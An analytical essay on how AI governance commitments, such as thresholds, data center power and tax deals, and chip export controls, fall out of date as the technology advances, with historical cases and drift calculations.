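# How long AI governance commitments last compared with the technology they bind

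## What does it mean for a commitment to outlast the technology it governs?

AI governance consists of the rules, agreements and promises by which governments and companies try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Most of these are commitments, meaning rules, contracts, promises or physical investments that limit later choices about AI. Examples include statutes, treaties, export controls on chips, company safety policies and data centers with long power contracts. People make commitments to last, because nobody can plan around a promise that its maker may drop at will, but the technology changes within months.

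A commitment outlasts the technology it governs when it stays in force after one of its built-in assumptions has become false. Every commitment has such assumptions, which are beliefs about the technology that must be true for the commitment to work as its makers intended. Some are easy to see because they are numbers. If a law applies only to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation, its drafters have guessed how much computation a dangerous model needs. Others are implicit in definitions, or in the omission of things the drafters did not expect.

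### Email after 180 days

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, an American privacy law from 1986, is a clear example. One part of it, usually called the Stored Communications Act, governs how police and other agencies can compel a provider to hand over a customer's messages. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, an agency needs a warrant for a message that has been in electronic storage for 180 days or less. After that, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2015 briefing *Stored Communications Act*, the agency may use a subpoena, or a court order that requires only reasonable grounds to believe the message is relevant to a criminal investigation, as long as the customer is notified at some point.

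Congress treated messages older than 180 days as abandoned because computers in 1986 had too little storage for people to keep many of them, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Email Privacy Act* (2016) report. This explanation fits the practice of email companies at the time, which often held copies for about three months to protect the integrity of their systems, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) report. A message still on the server after six months had stayed there twice as long as usual, and its owner had probably forgotten it.

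Then storage became cheap and people stopped deleting their mail. A message from last year is now part of an archive that its owner searches all the time, but it has less protection than one from last week, for a reason that no longer holds. In *The Next Generation Communications Privacy Act*, law professor Orin Kerr argues that changes in internet technology have altered the assumptions behind the whole statute, not just the one number, and that most reform bills merely tinker with it.

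The 180-day line has lasted even though Congress has repeatedly returned to the Act. According to the Department of Justice, Congress significantly revised the Act in 1994 and 2001, but the line survived both times. In 2010 a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that agents had violated the Constitution by obtaining 27,000 of a suspect's emails without a warrant. The Justice Department soon began to use warrants for email in all criminal cases and made this its policy in 2013. In 2016 the House Judiciary Committee voted 28 to 0 for a bill to abolish the line. The full House then passed it by 419 to 0, according to the *Jennings v. Broome* page of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. The bill did not become law. McCutcheon (2024) describes a decade of continuous but unsuccessful efforts at reform, and the line is still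 in the U.S. Code in 2026.

The outdated rule has lasted forty years, even though no one defended it in a roll-call vote, partly because some agencies came to depend on it and would lose something if it were repealed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, objected that it has no legal authority to obtain a warrant, so a warrant requirement would cut it off from messages held by providers.

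The 1986 Act was itself a revision of the 1968 wiretap law, which covered only communications that a human ear could hear and so left out email. Senator Patrick Leahy, who called the law "hopelessly out of date", asked the Attorney General about email in 1984, and Congress passed the new Act in 1986. The revision time is the time from recognizing that a rule is out of date to a corrected rule taking effect. It was about two years for the 1968 law. For the 180-day line, it is sixteen years since the *Warshak* ruling and still running, although the same legislature is responsible for both.

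### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars call the general pattern the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He had already argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technology is accelerating while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures deadlock, agencies must do ever more analysis before they can issue a rule, and court cases take years. As a result, he argues, some problems stay under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

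In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, assuming that carcinogens were rare and that the food supply could do without them. Research soon undercut that assumption by suggesting that at least half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not change the law until 1996.

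In the other case, Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to put heavier duties on states the further they were from meeting the ozone limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the way of measuring it. The scale of duties was still tied to the old limit, so it no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

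A rule can even fall behind before it becomes law. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) applies Marchant's idea to the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI, because it dealt with systems built for specific purposes. ChatGPT then came out, and in the last weeks of negotiation in 2023 the EU institutions were still fighting over how to treat the most advanced models.

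Regulators can wait until a technology has settled. Marchant accepts that this is sometimes right, since an early rule may lock in an inferior technology, and since law is partly there to provide stability. The standard account of the problem with waiting comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates his dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows its harms well enough to say what to change. The harms become visible only as people build it into products, scale it up and arrange their lives and businesses around it, and by then it is hard to change. Genus and Stirling gave the idea a full critical review in 2018, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

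The dilemma means that anyone drafting an AI commitment faces problems whether they write it early or late. An early commitment is based largely on guesses, while a late one has to overcome people who rely on existing arrangements, as the Securities and Exchange Commission relied on its subpoenas. Collingridge advised favoring decisions whose errors are easy to detect and correct, which shifts the focus from when to write a rule to how quickly its authors can fix it.

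### How fast AI moves

The answer depends on what one measures. Take first what AI systems can do. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025 in *Remote Labor Index*, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often evaluators rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then managed 2.5%. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who wrote a labor rule in the autumn of 2025 on the assumption that agents could do almost no freelance work to a professional standard was wrong thirteen months later. (A percentage has a ceiling, so this sixteenfold rise is a poor basis for extrapolation.)

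Prices have moved as quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, which is much steeper than the average.

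Physical inputs grow more slowly, though still quickly by the standards of other industries. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending on computing has grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, where it rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual reference for its growth is a 2024 Epoch AI estimate by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán, who found that training compute for leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The midpoint, 4.5, is a fair working value, but the data behind it end in May 2024.

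### Worst-case drift

These rates make it possible to say how far out of date a rule can get. Drift is the factor by which a measured quantity has moved since officials last set the rule. Suppose they review a rule on some day and choose a number that fits the technology on that day. They then have to consult, draft and vote, so the number takes effect only after the revision time, R years later. The next review comes T years after the first one, and its correction also needs R years to arrive. The number from the first review therefore stays in force until T + R years after the day it fitted. If the quantity grows by a factor g each year, drift at that moment is

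D = g^(T+R)

With g = 4.5, a four-year review (the interval the EU's AI Act sets for some provisions) followed by a two-year revision gives 4.5^6, or about 8,300. A one-year review followed by a six-month revision gives 4.5^1.5, or about 10.

The review interval and the revision time add up in the exponent, so saving a year on either reduces drift by the same factor. A rule with an annual review and a five-year revision drifts as far as one with a five-year review and a one-year revision. This is easy to miss because legislators can write a review interval into law and take credit for it, while revision time depends on procedure and politics. A corrected number is also out of date by the day it first applies, having already drifted by a factor of g^R, which is about 20 for a two-year revision at g = 4.5.

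The choice of quantity matters as much as the schedule does.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Drift: four-year review, two-year revision | Drift: one-year review, six-month revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold (Epoch AI) | 2.5 | 240 | 4 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing (Epoch AI) | 3 | 730 | 5 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing (Epoch AI) | 4 | 4,100 | 8 |
| Training compute of leading models (Sevilla and Roldán) | 4.5 | 8,300 | 10 |
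| Cost of a given benchmark score, falling (Epoch AI) | 13 | 4.8 million | 47 |

The third column is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, because growth at these rates for six years would run into limits, including one visible in the table. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year while the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the total rises 1.8-fold a year, or 34-fold in six years. A run that used 3% of a year's new computing power at the start would need all of it by the end, so one of the two rates would have to change. The true drift in training compute under the slow schedule probably lies between the first row and the fourth. Even the low end, a factor of 240, would make most numerical rules unworkable. The last column is much safer because it assumes the trend holds for only eighteen months.

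The formula can be rearranged to show how much time a drafter has. If a rule still works when its number is wrong by a factor of D, the combined time for review and revision, T + R, must stay below ln D / ln g. For a rule about training compute that can tolerate a factor of ten, the limit is about a year and a half.

The formula assumes that every review ends in a correction, and the 180-day line shows how optimistic that is. It also applies only to a static threshold, a fixed number written into the rule. A relative threshold is defined by comparison with the leading models or hardware of the day, so it moves with them and does not drift in this sense, though it can fail in other ways.

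### Two ways to fail

Drift concerns rules that last too long, but commitments that end too soon can do as much harm. A company might promise to stop training if its models ever reach some dangerous level of ability. The promise is easy to keep while the models are weak. It becomes hard to keep only as they approach that level, when the company's competitors are closest behind and its reasons for dropping the promise are strongest. If the company drops it a year before the models get there, the promise will have had no effect, however sincere it was. The field is then left in the second of Marchant's two conditions, with no oversight at all.

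Three lengths of time matter: L, how long the commitment stays in force; A, how long its built-in assumptions hold; and H, how long the danger it addresses takes to arrive. If L is greater than A, the commitment outlives its assumptions. If L is less than H, it ends too soon. A commitment that is never revised can avoid both failures only if A is at least as long as H. Fast drift shortens A. If the assumptions hold for eighteen months and the danger is five years off, no end date lets a fixed commitment avoid both failures, so it has to be revised.

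The power to correct a rule is also the power to weaken it. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, guards against the rule lasting too long, but it also lets opponents end the rule by blocking the renewal vote. A promise that its maker cannot amend is harder to weaken but more likely to last too long. Most remedies for one of these failures make the other somewhat more likely, so evaluating a remedy requires evidence on both.

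### If adoption sets the pace

There is a serious case against treating the speed of the technology as the speed that matters, as the discussion so far has done. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they hold that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so new treatments would still arrive at the pace of the trials. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), groups AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative and still "normal" in their sense.

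If they are right, the g that matters for many rules is the growth of use, which may be far lower than anything in the table. If the practice a rule governs grows by half each year, a four-year review and a two-year revision give a drift of about 11, close to what training compute reaches under the fast schedule. Rules of this sort cover who answers for bad advice from an AI system in a clinic, what counts as a student's own work, and which tasks need a licensed professional. The conduct they govern changes only when hospitals, law firms, schools and employers change, so rule-makers have time to revise them.

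Email existed when Congress wrote the 180-day rule into the 1986 Act, but the rule did little harm until adoption spread and ordinary people kept years of correspondence on other companies' computers. Congress could easily have repaired the rule before then, but did not. Kapoor and colleagues say that institutions need serious reform and that finding a bottleneck is only the start of the analysis, so their account is not a reason to relax.

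Slow adoption does not help other rules last. A fixed threshold on training compute goes out of date as developers train larger models and more models exceed it, whether or not hospitals buy them. Slow average adoption also does not prevent harms that need only a few users, since one criminal group can use a model that can break into computer systems before the rest of the economy adopts it. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue for defenses beyond aligning the models and restricting their spread.

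The hardest case is AI research itself, where the developer is also the adopter and few of the usual bottlenecks apply. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Rules about what a company may do with its own models before release would have to keep up with that growth. But when Kapoor and colleagues ran their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Both findings can hold, because researchers can rely heavily on agents for coding while the agents remain poor at choosing and judging research. How urgent these rules are depends on whether agents get better at choosing and judging research, which growth in their use for coding cannot show.

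Slow adoption can also disprove the assumption behind a commitment. A company might sign a twenty-year power contract because it expects customers to take up AI within three years. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, that expectation is the contract's assumption most likely to fail.

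## How long do data centers and their power and tax deals last?

A company that signs a twenty-year power contract for a new data center will probably install four successive sets of chips before the contract ends, and the building may still be in use after that. Chips are the only part of a data center that changes as fast as AI does, and most of the public commitments apply to the parts that change more slowly.

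### Chips and servers

Accounting rules require a company to spread the cost of a machine over its useful life, which is how long the company expects to use it. The yearly charge is called depreciation. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip. Depreciation is $10,000 a year if the useful life is four years and $5,000 a year if it is eight, although the chip and its price are the same.

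Companies often revise these estimates. Amazon raised the life of its servers from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024, then cut a subset of its servers and networking equipment back to five in 2025, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Amazon attributed the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and the change added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation. In the same reporting season, Meta (2025) raised the life of certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

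The investor Michael Burry thinks these useful lives are too long, and estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026) is not persuaded, and argues in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that useful life depends on a company's own replacement plans, so two companies can hold the same chip for different periods and both be right. A company that plans to sell after three years should also subtract the expected resale price, which narrows the gap between the two companies' yearly charges. An estimate that is too long eventually produces a visible loss, such as the roughly $920 million that Amazon recorded on equipment it retired early.

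The physical evidence favors the longer chip lives. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that cloud companies withdrew three older Nvidia chips about seven, eight and nine years after launch, none of them because the chips had stopped working. Cards installed well after launch served for less time. At one research cluster, technicians replaced 0.36% of one newer model and 0.82% of another per year. But a working chip may still be a poor use of electricity and floor space. Rajgopal writes that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs, because a rival can buy the same computing capability for less.

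Product cycles are much shorter than any of these lifespans. Amazon told its shareholders in spring 2026 that its Trainium3 AI chip had begun shipping at the start of the year and that the next version was about 18 months from broad availability. The two generations would therefore be about 21 months apart.

### Buildings and the equipment in them

Amazon expects its data centers to last more than 30 years, compared with five to six years for the chips, servers and networking gear inside. Cooling equipment, transformers and generators have lifespans in between. The closest category to these in Amazon's accounts is heavy equipment, which it depreciates over ten to thirteen years, according to the filings site edgar.tools. Gas plants and transmission lines usually run for decades.

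In July 2026 Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centers and office buildings from 15 years to 25, citing its operating history and expected use. Any building old enough to support a 25-year estimate predates current AI hardware, so that history is weak evidence about whether today's buildings will suit the chips of 2045. The change also means that more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases, which it leaves out of capital expenditure. Its expected capital expenditure for 2026 therefore fell from about $190 billion to about $175 billion with no change in what it plans to build, as techstock01 notes in *Microsoft*. Changes in reported capital spending can therefore misstate the growth of AI.

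About two-thirds of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the quarter to June 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. If equipping a data center also cost twice as much as building it, and its owner replaced the equipment at the same price every 5.5 years, equipment would make up about 90% of spending there over 25 years.

Companies have also signed leases that have not yet started. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) note lists $182.88 billion of these at the end of March 2026, mostly for data centers and similar sites. Some will not start until 2036, and terms run up to 30 years. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of such leases at the end of June, according to techstock01.

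### The public deals

In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, had closed in 2019 and agreed to restart. Such a contract, called a power purchase agreement, gives the power producer a buyer for long enough to justify the investment. Amazon also has long-term agreements to buy energy, which edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies* lists among the company's off-balance-sheet obligations.

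Under a law that Virginia passed in 2023, its sales tax exemption for data center equipment runs to 2035, and the companies that invest most can keep it until 2040 or 2050. Since the exemption covers equipment, it applies again each time the owner replaces the servers. An owner would buy about five fleets of servers from 2023 to 2050, and the state has to set a site's terms before anyone knows what the later fleets will cost. The owner buys most of them after the data center is built, when the state no longer needs to attract it. The tax may still affect where the later fleets go, though, because an owner could let an old site run down and put its next chips in another state.

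Utilities face the same problem with wires and substations. If a utility builds them for a data center that then uses little power, it recovers the cost from its other customers. On July 9, 2025, Ohio's utilities regulator ordered the utility AEP Ohio to file a tariff (a schedule of charges and conditions) specifically for data centers (PUCO 2025). The tariff applies to new or expanded projects above 25 megawatts, according to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*. Customers must pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity, even if they use less. The previous minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys.

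The contract lasts up to twelve years, with up to four years for the load to build up and eight more after that. During the build-up, the minimum rises from 50% to 65%, 80% and 90% of the contracted load, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*. After the eighth year, the customer can give three years' notice or leave at once for a fee equal to three years of minimum charges. A customer without a strong credit rating and a large cash reserve must also post collateral. In 2025, the Virginia utility Dominion proposed a 14-year minimum term and an exit fee for similar customers, according to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute.

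AEP Ohio applied for its tariff in 2024, so the change took a little over a year, while Congress has left the 180-day email rule in place for the sixteen years since *Warshak*. But the regulator exempted existing data centers from the tariff's full terms, so the change applied to new contracts and not to most old ones.

Amazon's 21 months between chip generations gives a common scale for all these lengths.

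| Layer or deal | Length | New chip generations in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, in the accounts of Meta | 5.5 years | 3 |
| Cloud chip models, from launch to withdrawal (Zeoli) | 7 to 9 years | 4 to 5 |
| Heavy equipment, in the accounts of Amazon (edgar.tools) | 10 to 13 years | 6 to 7 |
| Ohio data center contract (Data Center Frontier) | up to 12 years | 7 |
| Microsoft's reactor contract | 20 years | 11 |
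| Buildings, in the accounts of Microsoft | 25 years | 14 |
| Longest data center leases at Meta (*Commitments and Contingencies*) | 30 years | 17 |

### What the deals assume

All of these deals depend on a guess about future demand for computing. Evidence from 2026 strongly supports high demand in the near term. Amazon added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, expects to double its total by the end of 2027, and still cannot serve all its customers. Microsoft also reports more demand than capacity, and revenue from Azure, its cloud business, grew 43% in a year. These accounts come from companies that sell computing, but their revenue is firmer evidence of demand than their claims of shortages.

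Customer contracts are a poor guide to demand in year seven. By June 2026, Microsoft's customers had contracted for $678 billion of future business over a weighted average of 2.3 years, while Microsoft commits to buildings for ten or twenty. Amazon has a commitment of more than $100 billion from OpenAI, which reduces its risk as long as OpenAI can pay. Requests to utilities are also a poor guide. AEP Ohio had signed agreements to connect 4,000 megawatts of data centers by 2030, while developers had proposed another 30,000, according to News From The States. That was about three times the state's peak load.

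Some sites also depend on training staying concentrated. A developer trains a model in one long computation and then runs it for users, which is called inference. Training can happen far from any city, so a remote site with plenty of power suits it. Amazon's customers want inference close to their other applications and data, to avoid delays. If inference takes a growing share of computing, or if developers learn to split a training run across many smaller sites, a huge remote campus becomes less useful. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts such distributed training among the main threats to any policy that works by controlling computing power. The companies' 2026 reports don't settle how far distributed training will go, so a contract that pays off only if training stays in one place is risky.

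How long a data center stays useful may also depend on density, the amount of power and cooling it can deliver to each rack of machines. Rajgopal points out that new chips are not drop-in replacements for old ones and may need new buildings, power and cooling. Microsoft's 25-year estimate implies that it can adapt its buildings at a tolerable cost. Amazon's early retirements do not test this, because they concern servers. The first test for the buildings going up now will come when their machines are replaced in the early 2030s, after most of their tax and power terms have been fixed.

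### If demand falls in year seven

Suppose a company signs a twenty-year contract for 100 megawatts, and the utility builds lines and a substation that cost $10 million a year over that period. (The figures are invented and leave out interest.) The company replaces its servers every 5.5 years, so at the end of year seven it is using its second set. By then four newer generations of chips have appeared.

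Better chips could reduce the need for power. Amazon reports that Trainium3 does 30% to 40% more work per dollar than Trainium2. If work per watt also rose by 35% with each generation, chips at the end of year seven would do 3.3 times as much work on the same power, and the original workload would need only 30 megawatts. The site would use less power only if its workload grew by less than 19% a year. Current growth is far above that, so efficiency alone is unlikely to empty the building, though a slump in demand or a move of the work elsewhere could.

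Suppose the company leaves at the end of year seven, when thirteen years and $130 million of cost remain, and no new customer takes the capacity.

| Contract terms | Company pays after year 7 | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum payment, no exit fee | $0 | $130 million |
| Exit fee of three years' minimum charges, available at once | $25.5 million | $104.5 million |
| Ohio's terms, leaving after year 8 with the fee | $34 million | $96 million |
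| Ohio's terms, paying the minimum to year 12 | $42.5 million | $87.5 million |
| Minimum of 85% for all twenty years, no exit | $110.5 million | $19.5 million |

An exit fee is much better than nothing for the other customers, but in this example it still leaves them with most of the bill. The size of the fee matters less than the gap between the twelve-year contract and the twenty-year equipment. A company on Ohio's terms that waits until year twelve can leave without paying a fee, even though $80 million of the cost remains. Minimum payments help more when the company stays but uses less power. At 30 megawatts, it would pay $3 million a year with no minimum, $6.5 million under the old Ohio rule and $8.5 million under the new one.

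The assumption that nobody takes over the capacity is pessimistic, given how many developers are waiting in Ohio. If one customer fails for its own reasons, the utility can probably connect the next in line. But the queue would vanish in the case that matters most, when demand falls across the whole industry. EPRI quotes the Ohio regulator's finding that data centers bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers do not. In an industry-wide downturn, collateral is worth more than the exit fee, because some of the companies that owe the fee may be unable to pay it.

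Private power contracts divide the loss differently. A company that agreed to buy a reactor's output for twenty years but no longer needs it can resell the power and bear any difference in price. If the contract lets the company leave for a fee, the generator's owners bear any loss the fee doesn't cover. Households are at risk mainly when a regulated utility owns the plant and can add its cost to their bills.

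Clawbacks, which require a company to repay a tax benefit if it breaks the promises attached to it, are a weaker remedy for this problem. The promises usually concern jobs and investment. A company could meet both in the first three years, leave the building half empty in year seven and owe nothing, because it broke no promise. A clawback would help with a wrong forecast only if the state tied the benefit to continued use, or granted it separately for each refill of the building.

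Minimum payments for power make it slightly more expensive for a company to keep a promise to pause training when its models become dangerous. A company that must pay for 85% of its power whether it uses it or not saves little on electricity by switching machines off. The sums are small compared with the cost of idle chips, but both discourage a pause.

### Who can inspect the machines

When a company chooses a site for a data center, it also chooses which government's officials can enter the building, demand records and set conditions on its power supply. Export rules limit which countries can buy the best chips, and a treaty could one day admit foreign inspectors, but otherwise local law applies. A thirty-year lease that began in 2036 would keep the data center under that law until 2066. The host government is in the strongest position to ask for inspection rights before it grants the tax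 exemption and the grid connection. Afterwards it can still legislate, and the company cannot easily move the building, but the company can point to terms the state has already agreed to and threaten to put its next chips elsewhere.

A regulator can add some checks to a finished site. Facilities already meter their power, and cloud companies already keep records of who used which chips for how long. Ansari reports that, in cooperative settings, software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the method against a customer who tries to disguise the work, and a regulator cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone. The EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on computing figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

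Stronger verification has to be inside the chip. One design spreads thousands of tiny security blocks through the circuitry, and each block counts down a licensed allowance of computation. Another encloses the chip with a second processor that monitors every instruction and all the data going in or out. Manufacturers have to build either one into new chips. A third option adapts the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100 chips, so it is the only one with a realistic chance of reaching installed machines. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined cheat, because firmware can access the counters, which were made for debugging.

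Ansari adopts an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip companies started now, that would mean between 2032 and 2034. If the computing power of chips sold keeps rising 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found, and every chip sold after a certain date has a meter, the unmetered share of the total would fall to 40% after one year, 16% after two and under 3% after four. But the old chips would together still have as much computing power as the whole world had on the day metering began. Most could run for years after that, so an operator could avoid the meters by keeping some of them.

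## Have chip export controls kept up with chips?

Export controls take effect before any data center inspection because they determine which countries can buy the hardware. The United States has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the limits about once a year. It did something similar with whole computers in the 1990s. Congress's auditors followed those controls closely, so there is good evidence of how well limits on computing hardware hold up over time.

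### Limits on computers, 1992 to 2006

Officials measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The calculation, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), has three steps. An exporter worked out how fast each processing unit could do arithmetic, adjusted the result for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the units into one figure. (The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, became the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, in 2002.)

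The 1994 rule raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) dates the earlier threshold to 1992. From January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. In the third tier, which included China, Russia and India, civilian buyers could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license and military buyers up to 2,000, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The civilian limit then rose five times.

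| Announced | Civilian limit, countries such as China (MTOPS) | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8-fold |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold |

The limit grew about 1.7-fold a year on average, but the government did not change it for almost four years and then changed it five times in two and a half. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, so many of them would have needed an export license for China if the 1996 limit had stayed in place.

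The bureau could act quickly because American law exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from the usual public notice and comment. Congress slowed it down with the defense authorization act for 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If any reviewing agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. The President could raise this notification level only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change, though the licensing limit could still rise at once.

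The dates in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) show that a 180-day wait before raising the notification level was too long for the technology. The level rose to 6,500 MTOPS on January 23, 2000, nine days before the administration announced an increase to 12,500. The 12,500 level took effect on August 14, eleven days after the President announced 28,000. The 28,000 level took effect on February 26, 2001, and a higher one replaced it 22 days later, on March 20. The officials who chose each level judged it out of date at about the time it took effect. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days, according to the Federal Register (2002).

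### Too late and too early

In December 2000, GAO called the whole system of limits ineffective because the rules covered individual machines, and a buyer could link many small, uncontrolled ones into a cluster. In May 1999, a Commerce Department advisory committee had already reported clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, fifteen months before the President set a limit of 28,000. The reports to Congress justifying such changes were also thin. The August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers below the new limit.

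In 2002 the complaint was that the government had raised the limit too soon. The President had justified the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that GAO contacted all ten companies named in the President's report and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. Defense officials told GAO that the limit was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on an analysis of military uses. An Energy Department study had found that 10,000 MTOPS, about a twentieth of the new limit, would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers.

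By then the limit, which had started as an estimate of how much computing power was dangerous, had become an estimate of how much was already on sale everywhere. This is defensible, because banning the sale of something buyers can get elsewhere does little except hurt the seller. But it requires good evidence of availability, and Commerce officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for a formal study. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of 33 countries that coordinates such controls, still had a limit of 28,000.

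The State Department held that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control, but the Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine. Weapons laboratory staff had told GAO that clusters are harder to run than to build. If the Defense Department was right, the increases gave foreign buyers computing power they could not easily assemble themselves.

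### Replacing the unit

Replacing the unit, MTOPS, took far longer than changing the threshold. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS were a poor measure, as McLoughlin and Fergusson recount. GAO reported in 2000 that experts in government and industry considered the measure outdated and invalid. But the 1998 act had written it into law, and in 2002 the Commerce Secretary told GAO that replacing it would take a new statute. The following year the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the computer provisions. In 2004 Commerce convened the expert panel that GAO had asked for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced the new unit that April, after the President reported the change to Congress under the 1998 act.

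The replacement, adjusted peak performance, is a computer's peak rate of arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second (teraflops), multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers, and by 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. A vector machine reached it at 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary one at 2.5, so the limit was three times as strict for the specialized machines that worried officials most. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO reported that it could not establish how the agencies had arrived at 0.75. It also found that 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a license.

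The 2006 rule also revealed forgotten thresholds. One provision still referred to 500 MTOPS because officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it when they raised the main limits. Another, part of the controls on states that support terrorism, began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of an Intel 386, a processor from 1985. BIS kept that threshold and converted it to 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

### The AI chip rules

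The 2006 formula left out arithmetic on short numbers because cheap desktop processors did a lot of it, which inflated their scores. AI turned out to depend on this arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022 and 2023, does about 34 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers and 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The formula, which was built for scientific simulation, therefore misses most of what makes the chip valuable.

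On October 7, 2022, BIS announced export limits written for AI. Exporting a chip to China required a license if its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on, came to at least 4,800, and its interconnect exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. BIS evidently set the thresholds to cover Nvidia's A100, from 2020, which does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second (312 × 16 = 4,992) and has an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

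Nvidia responded in about a month. Its A800 was an A100 with the interconnect slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, so it met only one of the two conditions for requiring a license. In 2023 the company slowed the H100's interconnect in the same way to make the H800. That chip scored 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the performance limit, and Chinese companies could buy it legally. The rule was based on the assumption that slow connections would make fast chips much less useful for training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested that assumption when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

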